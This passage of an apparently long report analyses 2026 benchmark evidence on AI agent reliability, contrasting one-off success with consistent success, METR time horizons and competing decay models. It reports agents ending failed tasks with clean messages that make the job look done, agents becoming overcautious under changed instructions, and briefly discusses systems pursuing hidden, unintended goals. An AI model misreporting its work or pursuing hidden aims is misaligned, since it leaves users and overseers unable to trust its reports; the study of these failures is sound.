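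How much of an uneven profile is variation between attempts depends on whether the profile consists of individual successes and failures or of average scores. With individual results, a quarter to a half of the variance may come from chance differences between attempts. Those differences account for very little of a large gap between average scores on tests with hundreds of independent tasks.

A study that measured all three levels properly would need several domains, a few hundred tasks in each and at least two attempts per task, and would report each system's results separately. Two attempts are enough to estimate the variance between attempts. If a system averages 50 percent on 1,000 tasks and two attempts give different results on 20 percent of them, the share of variance between attempts is 40 percent, give or take about 5 points. Comparing domains on pass@5 and pass^5 requires at least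 five attempts per task. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) suggests a way to reduce this work by no longer repeating a question once the model's answers are clearly consistent, and using the remaining attempts on questions where they vary.

Testers should spread the attempts over different days to detect changes that affect a whole run, and have the grader mark some answers twice to measure how much of the variation comes from grading. They would also need people to do the same tasks, since a score of 90 percent in mathematics and 50 percent on images may only mean that the image questions were harder.

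## What happens when models try the same task again

Retrying a failed task helps only if the failure is intermittent. Several benchmarks published in 2026 gave each model between three and 20 attempts at every task, so their results show which failures a retry might fix. Whether a retry might help depends on the kind of task, and can differ greatly between two models with the same average score.

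### Easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related variants, and two of the scores treat each family as a single task. A model passes a family under family pass@4 if it succeeds at least once, and under family pass^4 only if it succeeds every time, on all the variants and on repeated attempts. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of single attempts correctly and scored 100 percent on family pass@4. Their family pass^4 scores averaged 85.8 percent and ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 percent.

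The mistakes cluster in a few families of prompts. The best models failed about 3 percent of their attempts and got through 86 percent of the families without a mistake. If each family takes 16 attempts, four at each variant, a model with a 97 percent chance of success on every prompt would get through only 61 percent of the families without a mistake. In the 14 percent of families where the best models made mistakes, they failed about one attempt in five.

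A model that fails one attempt in five might have a p of about 0.8 on each variant, or it might always solve three variants and usually fail the fourth. The score of 100 percent on family pass@4 shows that the best models solved at least one variant in every family of easy questions. It doesn't show that every failure was intermittent, because a model would earn full marks in either case.

The weaker models were far less consistent. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, family pass@4 was never below 98.5 percent, but family pass^4 was as low as 18.6 percent.

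Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, though that share depends partly on how many of the prompts include an image. Extra reasoning helped much less on prompts with images than on text prompts. That would make sense if a model misreads the image and then reasons correctly from the misreading. It might still misread the same image differently on another attempt.

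The scores probably understate how reliably models answer easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built a family around a prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, which excludes questions that every model always gets right. Even if all five models had p = 0.95 on a prompt, there would be a 64 percent chance of at least one failure in the 20 attempts. Some prompts were therefore included because of chance failures, and the same five models would tend to do better on them in new attempts.

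### Business tasks

Twenty attempts per task distinguish intermittent from persistent failure much better than three or four do. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports on 18 models that attempted each of 507 tasks 20 times in a simulated workplace called Thinkingbox. As in τ-bench, the agent follows a written policy while helping a simulated customer or employee. Thinkingbox's settings are a shop, a travel company, an insurer, an online bank and a consultancy. An attempt fails if the agent leaves any database record wrong, including one it had no reason to change.

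The results for four of the models show how differently the same score can arise. The last column gives the share of a model's failed attempts that fell on tasks it never solved:

| Model | Average success | Tasks solved every time | Tasks solved sometimes | Tasks never solved | Failures on never-solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 | 26% |
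| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 | 70% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 | 14% |

GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success but second on pass^20, with 46.9 percent against 47.5 for Claude Opus 5. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, 93.9 percent, but a pass^20 of just 17.6 percent. The naive formula makes even that figure too high, since Kimi-K3 solved only 13.4 percent of the tasks all 20 times.

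GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average. GPT-6 Astra is close to the imaginary model A, which always solves the same tasks, and Kimi-K3 is close to model B, which has a fair chance at every task. About 30 percent of GPT-6 Astra's failures were on tasks that it sometimes solved, and it solved those tasks on about half of its attempts. A retry after a failure will therefore succeed at most about one time in six. For Kimi-K3, the same calculation gives a limit of about one time in two.

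At 95 percent confidence, a model that failed a task in all 20 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 14 percent on that task, and one that solved it in all 20 could have a rate as low as about 86 percent.

On average, in about 80 percent of a model's failed attempts, the agent ran into an error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search while using a tool and did not recover. In one case, a newly promoted employee with read-only access to a system asked for permission to make changes. The agent confirmed that the employee qualified and tried to grant the permission, but the tool refused because the employee already had access. The policy said to treat a change in access level as a new request, and the agent failed the task.

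A retry also requires someone to notice the failure. In 81 percent of nearly 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models, the agent had changed a record and ended the conversation cleanly. A manager who read only the last message would often have thought the job was done.

Some of the variation between attempts comes from outside the agents, which makes them look somewhat more erratic than they are. The simulated customer always opens with the same words but phrases later replies differently, and occasionally makes something up. Two language models flagged 6.3 percent of a sample of replies as inventions or contradictions, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked. Faults in the software that ran the models also counted as failures.

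The test conditions can also make a failure look persistent. Each task has only one accepted final state of the database, and most models could write no more than 4,096 tokens at a time. A capable agent could therefore fail every attempt at a task that has a disputable answer or needs longer reasoning.

Developers can train a model out of intermittent failures more easily than persistent ones. To train Alibaba's small model Qwen3.8-27B, the Thinkingbox researchers chose 187 other tasks, excluding those it almost always failed or almost always solved. The method compares several attempts at one task and reinforces whatever the successful ones did, so it has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails. Training raised the model's average success on the benchmark from 51.7 to 60.8 percent.

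### Rewording the question

Most tests that repeat a task give the model the same prompt each time, but people phrase the same request in different ways. Faghih and colleagues had a language model reword questions from six benchmarks and kept the versions that two other models judged to have the same meaning. Human annotators agreed with those judgments about 97 percent of the time. The researchers then sorted the questions by whether a model answered all, some, or none of the wordings correctly.

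The share with mixed results varied widely between benchmarks. For the median model it was 55 percent on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and 37 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On two mathematics tests and a test of calling software tools it was between 20 and 24 percent. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, it was 6 percent, because every model got most questions wrong in every wording, and rewording a question doesn't help a model that doesn't know the answer.

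These figures could reflect ordinary variation between attempts. To test this, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question from three of the benchmarks and collected five answers to each wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than answers to the same wording. On TruthfulQA, for example, one Qwen model's answers disagreed 6.6 percent of the time with the wording fixed and 17.2 percent with different wordings. In the remaining combination, the model got about 1 percent of the questions right, which left little room for its answers to disagree.

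Repeating a fixed prompt therefore understates peak performance and overstates reliability. Suppose a question has two equally common wordings, and a model always answers one correctly and never the other:

| Five attempts | At least one succeeds | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, picked at random and repeated | 50% | 50% |
| A wording picked at random each time | 97% | 3% |

The average success rate is 50 percent in both rows. A tester who repeats one wording sees either five successes or five failures and concludes that the model is perfectly consistent, but users who each word the question differently have a 50 percent chance of success.

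The effect is smaller when the wordings differ less, but its direction is the same. It occurs because success rates vary between wordings of the same question, just as variation between tasks makes a benchmark's pass^k higher than its average score raised to the power k. In the experiment, spreading five attempts over five wordings raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points.

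Whether a failure persists therefore depends on what the tester varies. A model that fails a hundred times on one wording may succeed on its first try with another. The four models in this experiment are small or old, and stronger ones may be less sensitive to wording. Testing more wordings, however, could only increase the number of questions with mixed results.

### The same mistake every time

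Some of the clearest persistent failures occur when the agent has all the information it needs. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 97 tasks that involve analysing measurements from simulated factories. An analyst has to check that a process is stable before calculating whether the product stays within its tolerances, because the result is meaningless if the process is unstable. In 18 of the tasks the process is unstable, and the agent should switch to another analysis.

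Eleven of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on these 18 tasks, and the best passed two of them all three times. A pass^3 of zero is weak evidence of persistent failure, since an agent with a 30 percent chance of success on every attempt would score zero about 61 percent of the time. The first attempts are much stronger evidence, because only 6 of 234 succeeded. In 216 of the 234, the agent went on to calculate the tolerance figures anyway.

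The agents often detected that the check had failed. Across the whole benchmark, Peng and colleagues found 174 cases in which an agent recorded the correct result of a check and then ran the analysis that the result ruled out, so a lack of statistical skill did not cause these errors.

Changing the instructions helped some agents a great deal. When the instructions said that a justified stop counted as finishing the job, GPT-6 Astra's share of correct decisions after a failed check rose from 23 to 79 percent. But it also became too cautious, and its share of correct decisions when it should have carried on fell from 82 to 67 percent. DeepSeek-v4-pro stayed at 23 percent after a failed check, though in a smaller experiment it reached 44 percent when the instructions spelled out the statistical rule. A failure that recurs on nearly every attempt under one set of instructions can therefore become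 uncommon under another.

The scoring is also strict, because it penalises a forbidden calculation even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Experts reviewed 32 of the failures that followed a failed check. In 17, the agent reported a forbidden conclusion or recommended an action that the evidence did not support. In the other 15, the agent left out the invalid result or used a substitute that the experts accepted.

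The evidence is less clear for long software jobs. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of 284 tasks, which involved answering questions about a body of code, writing tests for it or reorganising it. GPT-5.4, the best performer, had an average success rate of 43.5 percent but solved only 29.2 percent of tasks on all three attempts (pass^3).

Those two figures limit how many tasks GPT-5.4 could have failed all three times. The remaining 14.3 points of the average must come from tasks it solved once or twice. These make up 21 percent of the benchmark if it solved each of them twice, and 43 percent if it solved each of them once. GPT-5.4 therefore failed all three attempts on between 28 and 49 percent of the tasks. It would surely solve some of those on a fourth or a tenth attempt.

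Claude Sonnet 4.6 provides one of the clearer examples of a persistent failure. It had to write a function that runs a piece of code once and returns the stored result on later calls. In all three attempts, its function ran the code again on every call.

Long lists of requirements make such failures more likely, because a model that keeps missing the same requirement fails every attempt. Answers about a codebase had to meet about ten requirements on average. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to explain why an email service sometimes forwarded replies to the wrong person. It reproduced the fault with test messages but never tried a message that matched no recipient, so it failed.

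Mehta (2026), in *Consistency Amplifies*, looked directly for repeated mistakes by running three models five times each on ten of SWE-bench's bug-fixing tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved most consistently and was the most accurate, succeeding in 58 percent of its runs. Mehta attributes 71 percent of its failures to a wrong assumption that it made in every run of a task. Claude failed 21 of its 50 runs, so 71 percent is 15 failures, probably from three tasks that it failed five times each. Three tasks are enough to show that such failures exist, but too few to show how common they are.

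*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 8,000 runs by four models. When an agent took at most two different sequences of actions over repeated runs of a task, its answers were right 82 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the model. With four or more sequences, that fell to 41 to 65 percent. Consistent behavior was therefore a good sign of a correct answer overall, but not on hard tasks, where 52 of 61 consistent cases were scored as wrong. By the paper's estimate, the agent had firmly settled on a wrong answer in about 70 percent of those 52.

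If an agent keeps failing a task because it takes the same wrong path, its behaviour should vary less on tasks it always fails than on tasks with mixed results. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) finds only a slight difference of this kind in how closely three runs of the same task followed a standard route to the solution. All three runs followed nearly identical paths on 25 percent of the tasks the agent always failed and on 23 percent of those with mixed results.

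Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that mixed results across attempts at the same task come partly from planning. Even with clear instructions, an agent may choose a different plan each time, and some plans work better than others when something goes wrong.

### Bias and variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use a similar distinction to ask how very capable systems will go wrong. Much of the worry about advanced AI is that a system will consistently pursue a goal its makers did not intend. A system might instead fail in inconsistent ways that serve no goal, which would look more like an industrial accident.

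Statisticians have long divided the error of a prediction into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average output and the correct output, and variance is the scatter of individual outputs around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 as the mistakes become entirely inconsistent.

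The split between bias and variance is simplest when each attempt at a task either passes, scoring 1, or fails, scoring 0. If the average score is p and the right score is 1, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up to 1 − p, the failure rate. Over many tasks, incoherence is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of 1 − p. This ratio is also the chance that a retry of a failed attempt would succeed.

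The researchers score SWE-bench this way, treating each unit test as pass or fail. For multiple-choice questions, they use a related formula based on the probability the model gives each option. Under the pass-or-fail formula, GPT-6 Astra's incoherence on Thinkingbox is at most about one sixth, and Kimi-K3's is at most about half.

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, two small reasoning models from OpenAI, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. On science questions, bug fixes and questions about AI safety, incoherence was higher where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

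Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this result. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those shorter and longer than the median. The longer attempts were about as accurate but much more incoherent. However, allowing more reasoning slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be more a symptom of incoherence than a cause of it.

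Faghih and colleagues' rewording experiments also give mixed evidence about whether reasoning makes models more reliable. When they turned on step-by-step reasoning in six Qwen3 models, the share of MMLU questions answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points on average, while accuracy fell by 3 points. On a test of school mathematics, reasoning raised that share more than it raised accuracy for all six models.

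Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be more incoherent, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Incoherence was higher in the larger of these models because bias fell faster than variance as size increased.

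Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the model's behaviour becomes less erratic. If a model's error falls from 10 percent to 2 percent and the part due to variance falls from 5 to 1.6, its incoherence rises from 50 to 80 percent. On the hardest questions, Qwen3's bias and variance both fell with model size, but bias fell faster, so incoherence rose. On a single pass-or-fail task, incoherence equals the success rate p, so a model that goes from never solving the task to solving it half the time becomes more incoherent by definition.

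Bias is also a poor measure of whether an agent has the wrong goal. An agent that never converts inches to centimetres has a large bias but no hidden aim, while an agent with a hidden aim might act on it only occasionally, which would count as variance. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge as a limit that their tasks had clear right answers, and they expect that bias could dominate where developers train a system towards the wrong objective.

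The Qwen3 models in the study have at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the other models date from 2025. On Thinkingbox, two of the strongest models of 2026 failed mostly on tasks they never solved. OpenAI's newer model was also more consistent than GPT-5.4, with 70 percent of its failures on tasks it never solved, compared with 26 percent for the older model. So the study gives good evidence that inconsistent failures are common, but it doesn't establish that they will dominate as models improve.

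The researchers found that averaging several attempts reliably reduces inconsistency when a task is easy to repeat. When they averaged the probabilities that OpenAI's o4-mini gave over several attempts at a science question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. An agent that acts in the world often cannot average its attempts, because it cannot undo actions such as sending an email.

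### Which weaknesses go away on another attempt

The best models' mistakes on easy text questions are probably mostly intermittent, and so are many errors in routine office work. For Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.4, about three quarters or more of the failed attempts were at tasks the same model solved on other attempts. Errors caused by a prompt's wording also count as intermittent, provided the next attempt is worded differently.

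When a model fails because it lacks a fact, trying again under the same conditions usually doesn't help much. The same is true of mistakes that come from how the model interprets its job, such as carrying on after a failed check or misunderstanding a bug report. A reference book may supply the missing fact, and clearer instructions sometimes correct the interpretation, as they did for GPT-6 Astra in the factory tasks.

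Large software jobs produce many failures that recur across attempts and many that don't, but three attempts are too few to tell how much each kind contributes. Errors in reading images are also hard to classify. Kelly and colleagues' results show that these errors are common, but not whether they recur on the same image. On LED-BENCH's engineering drawings, differences between questions and differences between attempts contributed similar shares of the variance, so neither kind of failure clearly dominates.

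Models also differ in how persistent their failures are, even on identical tasks. Most of Claude Opus 5's failures in Thinkingbox were persistent, while most of Kimi-K3's were not. Wang found that better models have more questions with a p near 0 or 1, which suggests that stronger models' failures may generally be more persistent. If so, retries will fix a smaller share of failures as models improve, but a model's failure on a task will better predict whether it will fail that task again.

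## Long tasks, and whether reliability keeps pace with peak performance

If an agent gets 99 percent of its steps right, and any wrong step ruins the task, it will finish a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time (0.99^100 = 0.366) and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. Small improvements per step therefore make a large difference to the completion rate. At 99.9 percent, the agent finishes the 100-step task 90 percent of the time.

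This calculation assumes that every error is fatal and that errors at different steps are independent. Real agents depart from both assumptions. A coding agent that writes a faulty line often sees an error message and fixes the line. If it fixes nine errors in ten, its failure rate per step falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and its success rate on 100 steps rises to 90 percent. But an agent has to notice an error to fix it, and most failed attempts in Thinkingbox ended without any sign of trouble.

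Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2 percent of steps in the other half. Its average success rate is still 99 percent per step, but it now finishes 57 percent of 100-step tasks, because the errors are concentrated in attempts that were likely to fail anyway. But the later steps of a long task may be harder than the early ones, or the agent may lose track of what it has already done. Either would lower the success rate.

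### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known measure of how agents cope with long tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, regardless of how long the agent takes.

METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the set contained 228 tasks, and for 29 percent of them METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure. METR normally runs each agent six times per task and fits a curve to the results:

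log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and a and b are constants for that agent. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which p equals 50 and 80 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. A forum post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's 80% horizon for the same model as 25 minutes.

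An 80% horizon is an average over tasks of a given length, not a measure of reliable performance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had been a coin toss, only one in 64 would have produced six successes in six runs. GPT-5's peak performance on these tasks was therefore about two thirds, and its reliable performance about one third.

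Horizons grew so fast in 2026 that METR ran short of tasks to measure them with. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) released its task set, only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

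*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, appeared in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Progress on some capabilities was still exponential, but when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

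METR gives several other cautions about its figures. The tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most work depends on context and has no exact test. The human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. Horizons also vary by domain, and METR (2026) says in a January note that those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that correcting the human times for people's failed attempts would lengthen the horizons by 28 to 47 percent but hardly change the rate at which they double.

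METR publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could determine the result. If a faulty test makes one task in a hundred impossible, even a perfect agent only just reaches 99%.

### Ord's half-life and its rivals

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's results follow from simple compounding. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a sample:

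success = 2^(−t/T)

T is the 50% horizon, since setting t = T gives 2^(−1) = 0.5. The horizon for any success rate s is t = T × log₂(1/s). The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32T, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145T, or T/69. The number 69 also appears in the opening example, where an agent with a 1 percent failure rate per step has an even chance of surviving 69 steps. If Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, then under this model its 80% horizon is nearly four hours and its 99% horizon is about ten minutes.

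Ord's model has just one adjustable number per agent and fits METR's data reasonably well, but not perfectly. GPT-5's 80% horizon was between a fifth and a sixth of its 50% horizon, while the model predicts a third.

Hamilton (2026) tried the next simplest curve from survival statistics, the Weibull distribution, where success = 2^(−(t/T)^k). When k = 1 this is Ord's model, and when k is below 1 the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted in February 2026 that his original hypothesis was probably wrong. For people, k was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

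Another rival drops the chain of steps altogether. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* compares an attempt to a chess game between the agent and the task, in which a longer task is a stronger opponent. In the simplest version, the chance that the agent wins is T/(T + t). The three curves compare as follows:

| | Constant risk (Ord) | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Chess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | T/3.1 | T/6.6 | T/4 |
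| 99% horizon | T/69 | T/1,160 | T/99 |
| Success on a task of length 4T | 6% | 20% | 20% |

For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the 99% horizon is about ten minutes on the first curve and 37 seconds on the second. METR's curve has an adjustable slope and fits slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that its 99% horizon is 20 times as long as the Weibull's. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

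Even the 80% horizon is less certain than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data for 26 models with more flexible curves and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2. An agent's success rate is therefore almost the same across that range, which includes GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, so a small error in the estimated rate can move the horizon by many minutes.

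Recovery from errors can explain why k is below 1 only if the agent gets better at repairs as it goes along. If it repairs nine errors in ten throughout a task, its half-life rises from 69 steps to about 690, but its 80% horizon also rises tenfold and is still a third of T. A mixture of tasks is a simpler explanation. If some tasks carry a higher risk per minute than others for a given agent, it will tend to fail the risky ones early. The average risk among the remaining tasks then falls, even though no single task becomes safer. METR's three thirds for GPT-5 point towards such a mixture. But METR bases its horizons on whether each run succeeded, with no record of the minute at which a run went wrong, so they can't show which explanation is right.

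### Success rates by task length

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, built a test specifically to vary the length of the task. It has 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, sorted by estimated human time. Ten openly available models made three attempts at each. The table gives average success rates in percent:

| Human time | All ten models | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-4.5 Air | Qwen3 30B |
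|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3 | 92.9 | 94.9 | 75.8 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8 | 92.9 | 89.9 | 47.5 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5 | 84.8 | 78.8 | 22.2 |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1 | 79.8 | 66.7 | 34.3 |

Every model did worse on the longest tasks than on the shortest, but some declined much more than others. GLM-4.5 Air scored highest on short tasks but came fourth on the longest, 13 points behind DeepSeek V3.

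Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than compounding predicts. They treat a task in the third row as four times as much work as one in the first, so Qwen3 30B should have succeeded 0.758^4 = 33 percent of the time, but it succeeded only 22.2 percent of the time. By the same calculation, however, eight of the ten models did better than predicted on those tasks, some by less than the margin of error. Results on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes were mixed. On average, success dropped quickly at first as tasks got longer and then levelled off, which looks more like Hamilton's curve than accelerating decline.

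Their explanation is also doubtful. They suggest that errors are correlated because an agent that makes one mistake tends to persist in it. But the compounding formula already counts an attempt as failed after its first mistake, and clustering the errors in fewer attempts leaves more attempts without any. Where a model's performance fell faster than predicted, the more likely cause is harder steps or the limits on each attempt, which ended after 70 steps or 120,000 input tokens. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first part of the job in 1 percent of its short attempts and 25 percent of its longest ones, so something other than the gradual accumulation of errors was going wrong.

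Task length mattered far more in some domains than in others. On a score that gives partial credit, software tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest groups, while document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Human time is a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to fail, because a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may take an agent four to eight actions, while a software task that takes a person just as long may take it 15 to 25.

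The study also reports that the four strongest models had much more variable results on long tasks than on short ones, and calls this a signature of capability. Most of the increase follows from the change in success rates, because the variance, p(1 − p), grows as the success rate p nears 50 percent. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 94 percent on the two shorter groups of tasks to 83 percent on the two longer ones. That drop alone would multiply the variance by 2.4, and the measured figure was 2.6. Llama 3.1 8B's success rate fell from 18 percent to 5 percent, further from 50, and its variance shrank.

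None of the ten is a leading model of late 2026. The figures are also success rates on single attempts, so they don't measure reliable performance.

### The Princeton reliability study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) set out to measure reliability separately from success. They tested 14 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and late 2025 on the 165 GAIA questions whose answers are public and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out 24 other airline tasks in which an earlier study had found errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

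Rabanser and colleagues computed twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency measures whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources. Robustness measures how well the agent's success rate holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions. Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. Safety measures how often and how badly the agent breaks rules. The overall score averages only the first three groups, and the researchers left safety out because an average would hide rare disasters.

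Over 18 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, from about 30 to 75 percent. Most agents handled failing tools well, but many did worse when instructions were reworded. Newer models broke fewer rules. Agents' stated confidence came closer to their true success rate, but on GAIA most became worse at telling which individual answers were wrong.

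The consistency metric divides the variance of a task's five results by p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. This is meant to separate consistency from ability. But when every result is 0 or 1, the variance always equals p(1 − p), apart from a small correction for the number of runs. A task therefore scores 100 percent if all five attempts end the same way, and zero or slightly less otherwise. A task with four successes scores no better than one with two. An agent with a 95 percent chance of success on every task would score only about 77 percent, while an agent that always failed would score 100.

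A model can therefore become much more dependable without any gain on this metric:

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Solves every time | 20% | 50% |
| Mixed results | 40% | 40% |
| Never solves | 40% | 10% |
| Outcome consistency | about 60% | about 60% |

In this invented example, pass^5 has risen from 20 to 50 percent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Smaller models may also score as consistent because they fail more tasks every time.

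The study has other limits. Twenty-six tasks are very few, two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, and the faults and rewordings were random, with no adversary choosing the worst ones. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the project's online dashboard, extends the comparison to models spanning 24 months but uses the same two benchmarks. In November 2026 it still showed reliability improving slightly while accuracy climbed steadily. It also reports that calibration and safety have improved but consistency has made little progress, and interprets this as a sign that developers have not yet made consistency a target.

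### Lag or delay

METR's data support the view that reliability follows peak performance after a delay. METR reports very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons and expects the same at higher success rates. For GPT-5, the 80% horizon was 5.5 times shorter than the 50% horizon. If that ratio holds and both horizons double every four months, the pace Newsroom America gives, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about ten months after the 50% horizon does. Thinkingbox also suggests that newer models can be more reliable, since GPT-6 Astra solved far more tasks on all 20 attempts than GPT-5.4 did, despite a lower average.

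Some early-2026 results seemed to show a widening gap between 50% and 80% horizons. Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% one. A month later, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had generally made 80% horizons too short and, for strong models, 50% horizons too long. The mistake would have exaggerated the gap, though probably only slightly. The 80% figures are still disputed, and *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are wrong by a factor of ten.

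Evidence from real work is less favourable. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, by the company's November figures, agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

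Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal data with an extrapolation of METR's trend. The extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's, which would make those estimates about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Naam concludes that the benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do.

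The contrast is real, but part of it may come from tasks that no agent could have completed. Naam's article lists this objection. Suppose 15 percent of requests are impossible because they are too vague or the agent lacks access to a file. To succeed on 80 percent of all requests, the agent then has to succeed on 94 percent of the possible ones. In Ord's model, this higher requirement shortens the 80% horizon by almost three quarters, but the 50% horizon by less than a quarter. A very short 80% horizon can therefore reflect a fixed set of tasks that always fail.

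For well-specified tasks of a given length, "delay" describes the evidence better than "lag". Agents in 2026 succeed on most software tasks that GPT-5 completed only half the time. The gap persists at the frontier because agents keep becoming able to do longer tasks, and at first they succeed on those only occasionally. The length of the delay depends on the success rate required. Nobody has measured the 99% horizon, but if horizons double every four months, it would trail the 50% horizon by two years on Ord's original curve and by nearly three and a half years on the Weibull curve.

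## Misuse: when one success is enough

Peak performance is the natural measure of misuse risk because an attacker needs only one successful attempt and can discard the rest. If the attacker can retry, pass@1 understates the risk and pass@k is the better measure.

The argument depends on four conditions: each attempt takes little time or money, the attacker can recognise a success, a failure does the attacker little harm beyond the wasted attempt, and failures don't alert anyone who could stop the next attempt. If all four hold, even a system that nearly always fails is useful to an attacker.

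### What retries are worth

Suppose a system has a 2 percent chance of success on each attempt. An attacker who can try 100 times without penalty has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

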